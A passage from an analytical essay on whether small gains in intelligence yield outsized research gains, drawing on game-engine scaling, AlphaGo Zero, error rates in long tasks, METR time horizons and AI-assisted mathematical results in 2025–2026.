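The best human ratings fall in the second row, where the gain per doubling is already well below the gain for weaker play. The one doubling that took the program past both Kasparov and Carlsen brought 175 points, but the doublings just before and after it brought 86 and 53, and the results vary like this elsewhere too.

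It is less certain how much of the decline is real. The last doubling brought only 14 points, but that figure comes from just 100 games, and near-perfect opponents mostly draw. In a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, each doubling brought more than 70 points until about four million positions per move. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates that today's best chess programs gain almost nothing from a doubling, but suspects they would gain more if the rules did not allow draws.

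In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game without draws, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, on both small and large boards. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games.

Jones had wondered whether performance would show spikes, which might mean that a network had learned some key insight. He found none, though he cautions that Hex has unusually simple rules. He also noticed that a very simple model gives the same two-thirds win rate. In this model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, whether they have ten and twenty draws or a million and two million. If Hex works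 like this, doubling the compute brings the same advantage at every level.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same relation in Connect Four and Pentago, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits it to tasks without an opponent by comparing the scores of different training runs as if they had played each other. In these studies the gain per doubling is constant over a wide range, and in chess it seems to shrink at the top. None of them shows the gain growing near the level of the best humans, although we would expect it to if the argument about Einstein is right.

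### AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence from games for a rapid rise is AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that DeepMind presented in October 2017. It learned Go without human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used the network to look ahead and choose better moves than the network could alone. The network then trained to imitate those choices and to predict the winners of the games it played against itself. This made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

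AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after three hours it played much like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives a rating of about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the best human player. AlphaGo Zero therefore went from beginner to roughly the level of the best human in about a day and a half.

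Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side of the debate with Robin Hanson. By his account, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than the basic design of an AI. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", his word for an extremely fast rise in capability.

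The ratings partly support him. DeepMind's programs rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 5,185 two years later. That is about 1,000 points a year, compared with a long-run average for Go of 84 points a year, according to Thompson and colleagues. Much of the gain came from modest changes in design. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points, and that merging two networks into one added about another 600. This is good evidence for one of the claims implied by "cascade", that a small change in design can bring a large rise in ability.

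The Go record is weaker evidence that progress is especially fast near the top of the human range, because Go programs improved very fast both below and above the champions' level. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo points. DeepMind's first version was about 1,200 points stronger, and that whole gain was below the level of the best humans. AlphaGo Master later gained about 1,100 points over its predecessor, AlphaGo Lee, all of it above that level.

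AlphaGo Zero's training was also a feedback loop, in which each improvement helped to produce the next. The loop did not speed up after passing human level, which counts against the idea that such loops naturally do. A second run, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and finished 1,446 points above the level that the first run had passed in 36 hours. The loop improved the games that the network learned from, but not the learning method. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, told AFP (2017) that the clever insights behind AlphaGo Zero came from humans, and that he would start to worry when software suggested them.

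### Thirty years and three days

People took thirty years to invent a method that could beat the best Go players and to build computers fast enough to run it, whereas the three days cover only the time the method ran. A network that starts with random moves and ends far above the champion has to pass every human level on the way, and with enough hardware it passes them quickly.

The required hardware would have been out of reach for most of those thirty years. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero also played 4.9 million games against itself in its three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

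A new training method could likewise take an AI past Einstein's level in a single run, after years of systems that fell short. That would be dangerous even if the returns to intelligence were steady, because developers who tested only the finished system would never see it at Einstein's level.

### What research lacks

A computer can simulate Go perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result. A program playing itself also always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it never meets one too strong to learn from. Einstein, by contrast, waited years for astronomers to measure the bending of starlight during an eclipse, and more thinking would not have shortened the wait. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that humans had still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

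Every game of chess also starts with a full set of pieces, whereas scientists use up the easy problems. Oil exploration, which Thompson and colleagues also studied, is more like science in this respect. At BP, tenfold more computing power was associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher in exploratory offshore drilling. With the same computing power, the success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year because the easier wells had already been drilled. BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable data, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

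Games may also understate what greater ability could do in science. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that chess engines beyond a certain strength can already beat any human, so further improvement can't win them many more games against people. Perfect play sets another limit. Draughts programs passed the best humans in 1994, and by 2007 researchers had worked out how either side can always force a draw. Physics has no known limit of this kind, and a mind well beyond Einstein's might still find plenty to discover.

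## Long tasks and small reductions in the error rate

The clearest way a small gain in ability could bring a large gain in research output is by reducing mistakes in long tasks. If a proof has hundreds of steps and one mistake ruins it, a mathematician who makes slightly fewer mistakes may finish many more proofs.

Suppose that every step must succeed, that each succeeds with probability p, and that mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the number of steps completed half the time is

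H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing a 300-step proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 steps | Practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps | 5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps | 74% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps | 97% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is an increase of less than one percentage point, but it makes the 300-step proof 15 times as likely to succeed. The gain in the next row is much smaller, because a mathematician who already succeeds 74% of the time has little room to improve on a proof of that length.

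The scale problem also applies to the step from 99% to 99.9%, which looks small in percentage points but removes nine errors in ten. A typist who makes one mistake in a thousand words is much better than one who makes ten. Measured in errors, the returns are proportional, because a tenth of the errors allows a task about ten times as long. This holds in every row of the table, though only roughly in the first, so the formula gives no reason to expect a special point near Einstein's level.

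### An experiment with a fixed plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that AI progress can look slower than it is. If accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, then to 84% and 92%, each gain is smaller than the last, but the length of task completed half the time doubles with each gain, from one step to two, four and eight.

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out long tasks when no planning or outside knowledge is needed. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

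The seven models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even where their first-turn accuracy was nearly the same.

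Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. The formula already treats a task as failed after the first mistake, so this effect matters most in work where a model could otherwise recover.

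Making models larger had not removed this weakness, but thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, did not have it. The accuracy of the thinking versions of Qwen3 at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer in view was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains them more to succeed at the task than to produce a likely continuation of the text. Another is that their earlier reasoning is no longer in view, so they start afresh each turn.

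In another test, the models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up lists of up to 2,176 words correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps and look equal, although Gemini made 18 times as many errors per step.

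### How long a task AI agents can complete

Adding up numbers is very different from research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures AI agents, which are models that work through a task with software tools, on more varied work. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then estimates each agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the agent succeeds at it half the time. The agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

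For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

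In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original 2025 study, it doubled every seven months.

A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon. If agents fail at a steady rate, GPT-6 Astra must make about one-seventeenth as many fatal errors per hour of human work as GPT-5 did. So the very large gain in results reflects a very large gain in reliability.

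These horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

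A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

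The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

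GPT-5 fits a constant failure rate only loosely. A constant rate would put its 80% horizon at about a third of its 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes, but tdko, a LessWrong user, gives METR's figure as 25 minutes. For 25-minute tasks, a constant rate would predict 88% success.

Repeated attempts are stronger evidence against the simplest version of the model. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about one task in 32 would have had six identical results. GPT-5's success therefore depended much more on the task than on chance slips. On the tasks it always failed, avoiding a few slips would probably have changed little.

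### An extra standard deviation

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2026 that even a modest gain in what an AI can do in a single attempt may bring huge gains in long agentic work, if the AI can use unlimited computation. He compared this to an extra standard deviation of human intelligence, which might not be obvious over a short period.

Nobody has measured how much an extra SD reduces errors in research. For a rough estimate, suppose that each step of a project behaves like a typical IQ-test question, on which the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. An extra SD then cuts the error rate by a factor of about 3.7. For a researcher who used to get 99% of steps right, the chance of completing a 300-step project would rise from 5% to 44%. On a ten-step project, it would rise only from 90% to 97%, so a short test would barely reveal the difference.

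The arithmetic supports Hsu, but it applies equally to beginners. A novice who gets 91% of steps right has a 6% chance of completing a 30-step task, and an extra standard deviation would raise that to 46%.

The argument about Einstein concerns a much smaller lead, about 2.4 IQ points on a bell curve. By the same estimate, that lead would raise the chance of completing the 300-step project from 5% to 9%. The project would need about 1,200 steps for the better physicist to be ten times as likely to complete it, and even that physicist would then succeed less than once in 17,000 tries.

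In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts from the time of GPT-4, Steve Newman offers a different reason for steep returns. He looks mainly at how long work takes. People divide a project into smaller and smaller parts until each can be done in one intuitive step. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each needs four times as long for the whole project.

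Large projects have more than two levels, so the differences compound further, much as they do in Shockley's model of scientists' skills. Someone who is 20% better at each of five levels would finish about 2.5 times as fast.

Newman's example is an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One can find the total distance the fly travels by adding up its shorter and shorter trips as an infinite series, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, von Neumann gave the answer at once and said he had summed the series. Newman admits he isn't sure how this affects his theory.

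Finding a shorter plan makes success more likely even if accuracy per step stays the same. At 99% accuracy, cutting a proof from 300 steps to 150 raises the chance of completing it from 5% to 22%. A more intelligent mathematician may therefore benefit from finding shorter proofs as well as from making fewer mistakes per step.

Newman doesn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. He thinks it could be nearer to three if progress depends mostly on routine work and waiting for experiments, or nearer to a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in existing data.

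### Repairs and missing ideas

One mistake rarely ruins a research project for good. Einstein held a mistaken theory of gravity for more than two years and still reached the right one. If a researcher notices every mistake immediately and redoes the step, a 300-step project takes about 303 attempts at 99% accuracy and just over 300 at 99.9%. The more accurate researcher therefore needs only about 1% fewer attempts, despite being 15 times as likely to complete the proof when a single mistake was fatal.

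Most research falls somewhere between these extremes. If each mistake adds as much work as 100 steps, the project takes the equivalent of about 600 steps at 99% accuracy and 330 at 99.9%, so the more accurate researcher is 1.8 times as fast. Greater accuracy helps most where mistakes are hard to find or undo. It should help less in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a proof.

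Finding mistakes is also a skill, and its benefit can multiply that of making fewer. Someone who makes one mistake in 100 steps but catches nine in ten of them can complete about as long a proof as someone who makes one in 1,000 and catches none. If greater intelligence halves both the number of mistakes and the share that go unnoticed, the proof can be four times as long. But a colleague can find some of the mistakes instead, as Hopf did when he found the error in Einstein's thesis that Einstein had missed.

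Reliability helps much less when a project depends on an idea that is hard to find. Suppose a proof has 299 routine steps, each of which a mathematician gets right 99.9% of the time, and one step that requires an idea the mathematician has a 5% chance of finding. The chance of completing the proof is 3.7%. Perfect accuracy on the routine steps would raise it only to 5%, while doubling the chance of finding the idea would double the chance of success. General relativity was probably more like this. Hardly any of Einstein's rivals had a plan comparable to his, so slips in carrying one out don't explain why they failed.

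AI agents also do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate, but on evaluation design Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

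The difference is large in everyday research too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters extrapolated from METR's measurements. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the two companies' horizons at about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which METR's original tasks mostly lacked because a computer had to be able to score them.

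## AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is the first research field in which AI systems have surpassed the best humans. It differs greatly from the messy office work behind Naam's figures because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check which. In July 2025 the best systems could win gold in a contest for school students. By November 2026 one of them had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. That is an enormous gain in research output, but it supports the argument about Einstein only if the gain in intelligence behind it was small.

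### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, though several students scored higher. A year earlier DeepMind's systems scored 28, took up to three days on a single problem, and needed people to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 models read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. The main change was that the 2025 models were thinking models.

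Olympiad problems have known solutions. The next test was the list of more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, some famous and some that hardly anyone had tried. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found solutions that were already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, working with the proof-checking system Aristotle, solved problem 728 with very little human help. Around then, Terence Tao estimated that AI tools succeeded on only one or two percent of the Erdős problems people gave them. Later in the year the economics blog Noahpinion described solving them as "almost child's play for the best AI models". It also reported that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra.

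On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. As Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*, the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and reported solutions or progress on 372. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

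The most important result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of the complex plane with real parts between 0 and 1, and if the hypothesis is true, their real parts are all 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴ that is 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof needed far more than three hours of computing, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it.

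On October 26, OpenAI published another announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The same day, OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles, is false. The company described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

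On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he produced with the company's model Claude. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge released a four-page note and a proof written entirely in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but no ordinary paper. The Lean community soon confirmed that the proof is correct.

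Two weeks later OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model found a space that can be deformed into a four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for this counterexample, while six accompanying manuscripts contain broader claims.

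### How much the models had changed

One measure of the step is log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and writes that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so better text prediction probably contributed little to Olympiad gold and the first Erdős solutions. These came from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer. The 2026 results, however, coincided with a large drop in perplexity, which Mowshowitz says began with GPT-5.3.

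The drop in log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 can look small or large, depending on the measure. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability that the model gives the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% to 47% on average (a geometric average). Over a passage of 1,000 pieces, this raises the probability of the whole text by a factor of about 10⁶⁵. At the pace that Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to early 2026, the drop would have taken nearly seven years.

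Text also has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki points out that as models approach this floor, tiny drops in perplexity could come with huge gains in intelligence. If the floor is at 0.6, for example, the avoidable part of the error fell by almost half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Near a floor, every improvement looks small in the original units, so his remark is an instance of the scale problem, although it resembles the claim about Einstein.

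The raw computing power used to train models may not have grown much. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and often far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵. If raw computing power grew little, most of the growth in effective compute came from better algorithms and data, which counting chips would not measure.

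### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Kaplan answered Pachocki's proposal on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own curve, along with scores on a capability index that combines many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, item response theory, which places models and test questions on a single scale, so that a model's score predicts which questions it will answer correctly. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how loosely perplexity and ability can be connected:

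| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical perplexity and scored 130, 133 and 140. Perplexity therefore misses what reinforcement learning adds, which is Kaplan's first objection. He also argues that a laboratory could change a model's perplexity by training or testing it differently, and that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He still considers perplexity an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, and he wants to combine it with other measures.

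Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI rose by about 6.9 points per year of release date. The best open models of each date improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. A linear formula using only perplexity and release date fitted the scores well, with no obvious need for a sharp bend. But these models were behind the best closed ones, so there might still be a bend at higher capability levels.

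The index can also be used to estimate roughly how much the models improved between Olympiad gold and the October release. On Epoch AI's trend, the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year, or about 20 points over those fifteen months. That is close to the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, although Anthropic's index and Epoch's are not identical. The difference between those two models was clearly large to anyone who used both. Epoch AI also found that the best scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. None of these measures supports the idea that a slight improvement in the models produced the new mathematics, though none was designed to compare a good mathematician with a great one.

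### A model that needs no cascade

Steady progress in ability can still produce a sharp rise in the number of problems solved. Suppose that the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve, and that a system solves every problem below its own level of ability. If its ability is a, measured in SDs from the average difficulty, it solves a share Φ(a) of the problems, where Φ(a) is the area under the bell curve to the left of a. The table shows a system that improves in equal steps of 0.76 SD.

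| Ability | Share solved | Solved out of 4,000 | Increase over the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.09 SD | 0.1% | 4 | |
| −2.33 SD | 1% | 40 | 10 times |
| −1.57 SD | 6% | 233 | 5.9 times |
| −0.81 SD | 21% | 836 | 3.6 times |
| −0.05 SD | 48% | 1,920 | 2.3 times |

A system one step below the top row would probably solve none of the 4,000 problems and would seem to have no research ability. Three steps later, it would solve more than 200. Mathematicians would see a sudden breakthrough, even though the system had improved evenly.

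OpenAI's October results fit the third row almost exactly, since 63% of 372 is about 234 full solutions. Under the table's assumptions, a system one step weaker would have solved about 40 of the problems, and one two steps weaker only four. The match is partly luck, because the rows depend on where the table starts. But it shows how the same kind of progress as in the quieter years before could produce a release that looked like an explosion.

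Real systems have no such sharp cut-off, because they sometimes solve a hard problem and fail an easier one. If the chance of success falls gradually with difficulty, following a cumulative bell curve with spread s, the share solved becomes Φ(a/√(1+s²)). The pattern stays the same, but the system needs larger steps to move through the same rows. With s = 1, each step is 1.07 SD instead of 0.76.

Older AI tests show a similar S-shaped curve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, according to Understanding AI. The next models gained only a few points, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Someone who saw only the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 might have expected large gains to continue.

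The model's weakness is that nobody has independently measured how difficult open problems are. A suitable choice of units can make any rise in the number of solutions look like steady progress, so the model's fit with the October results shows that a cascade isn't needed to explain them but doesn't rule one out. A better test would be to measure a later system's improvement on other tasks, then run it on the same 4,000 problems. If it had improved by the same amount again, the bell curve predicts about 3.6 times as many solutions. If the multiplier grew instead, the returns would be steeper than the model allows.

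### Famous problems and chain reactions

Some evidence does point to steeper returns. Leech and colleagues note that the results from OpenAI's model include 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as most important. That is 18%, about twice the rate for the whole list of 4,000. Importance is not the same as difficulty, famous problems have a large literature to draw on, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power on them. Still, neglect is a poor explanation for so many important results, because a model that had mostly solved easy problems nobody had worked on should have done worse on famous ones.

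That explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis even less well. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky points out that people had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. So nobody could have picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy for AI. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and one week before the announcement they expected it around 2035.

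A cascade isn't needed to explain the forecasters' error, however. A single problem goes from unsolved to solved in one step even if ability rises smoothly, and nobody knew in advance how much ability this one needed. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's perplexity curve that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point. Forecasters can predict the rise in ability accurately and still be wrong about when a given problem will be solved.

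Discoveries that make other discoveries possible would be a better sign of a cascade, and several appeared in the autumn of 2026. The October release included a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and that proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four papers in the release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline for the full proof begins with another OpenAI result announced on October 6 and ends on November 16, so one company's discovery may have helped another company's model within six weeks. The local smoothing conjecture also implies two other central conjectures in analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle, which humans had not settled in three dimensions until 2025.

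Such a chain sustains itself only if each result makes at least one more problem solvable on average. If 100 results make 20 others possible, those 20 make four more possible, and so on, the total is only 125. Mathematicians have so far pointed out few links compared with the hundreds of results, which suggests that the chain adds to progress but doesn't sustain itself. But they have had only weeks to look, and a result as useful as the one on the zeta function may take years to have its full effect.

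Logical implications between problems can also inflate the count of problems solved. A proof of local smoothing that settles three famous conjectures counts as three solved problems, but the model had to overcome only one difficulty. The count can therefore triple with no change in ability, which matters for any estimate of the returns to intelligence.

### Many attempts and cheap checking

OpenAI got so many results partly because it tried so many problems. A mathematician who spent only a month on each would need 333 years. The model solved problems within its reach that no suitable person had had time for, including many that a human expert could perhaps have solved. Some of the release is therefore a backlog, which a system can clear only once.

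The results cost little to produce. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each one took $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed problems cost as much as successful ones, the whole sweep cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per problem with a result.

Repeated attempts can also make up for low reliability. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding one in 100 attempts. More computing could then look like more intelligence. But three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result is too little to run 10,000 agents, as earlier work had done. For the typical October result, the model seems to have become better at mathematics, not just to have made more attempts. This may not apply to the two big results on the zeta function, because one used a special procedure and an expert guided the other.

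Attempted proofs are useful only if someone can tell which are correct, and checking them became much faster in 2026. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts months or years. In May, Meta released translations of 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In early September, a team of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code. By November 9, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, the same job took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

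This may help explain why so much happened in the autumn. A model doing a long task does not need near-perfect accuracy if it can find and redo wrong steps, and Lean finds them automatically. The tool could therefore create a real threshold effect, in which a small improvement in translating proofs into Lean greatly extends the length of argument a model can manage, even if its mathematical insight stays the same.

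Easy checking cannot explain all of these results, though. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the October results, and at the time nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's models found the proof of local smoothing on October 18 and translated it into Lean the next day, so Lean confirmed an argument that already existed. Disproofs are simpler to check because a single counterexample can settle a question, as with the Jacobian conjecture, but only 21% of the October results were counterexamples.

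AI's results in mathematics are also a limited guide to other sciences, because mathematical answers are easy to check. The blog Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that this is why AI does so well at mathematics and code, whereas most important questions require new facts about the world. The blog also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence has an upper limit and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder". Mathematicians were evidently not close to any such limit in their field. But Chollet allows that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, and these may have mattered more than cleverness.

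### Old ideas in new combinations

*Towards Keeperhood* credits Einstein with seeing deep connections slightly better than his colleagues. Number theorists have studied the argument behind the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in detail, so it is the best case for judging whether the AI systems also saw such connections or worked through standard methods at a length no human would attempt.

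Mathematicians had long expected that proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would require new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed none and instead uncovered hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques the proof uses in part, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford considered the result AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then, "by quite a margin". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

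The deep connections the model found were between ideas that people already had. General relativity began in a similar way, when Einstein asked his friend Grossmann for help and combined his own idea about free fall with a geometry that Grossmann found. A language model has less need to ask for such help, because it was trained on nearly all of mathematics.

Knowing more techniques can greatly increase research ability, even without greater intelligence. Someone who knows 50 techniques can combine them in 1,225 pairs, while someone who knows 500 can form 124,750 pairs, about a hundred times as many, and about a thousand times as many combinations of three. Most combinations are useless, and judging which ones are promising takes skill. But if solving many open problems took an unusual combination more than a brilliant new idea, a system with ordinary judgment and enormous knowledge could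 solve problems that cleverer people had failed to solve. Its success would then be little evidence of what a few extra IQ points would do for a physicist.

In his account of the full proof, Alpöge credits Claude with more than breadth. The starting point was a method Sergei Stepanov used for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The method builds a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so if each point accounts for m of them, there are at most d/m points. This fails for whole numbers because repeated zeros involve derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

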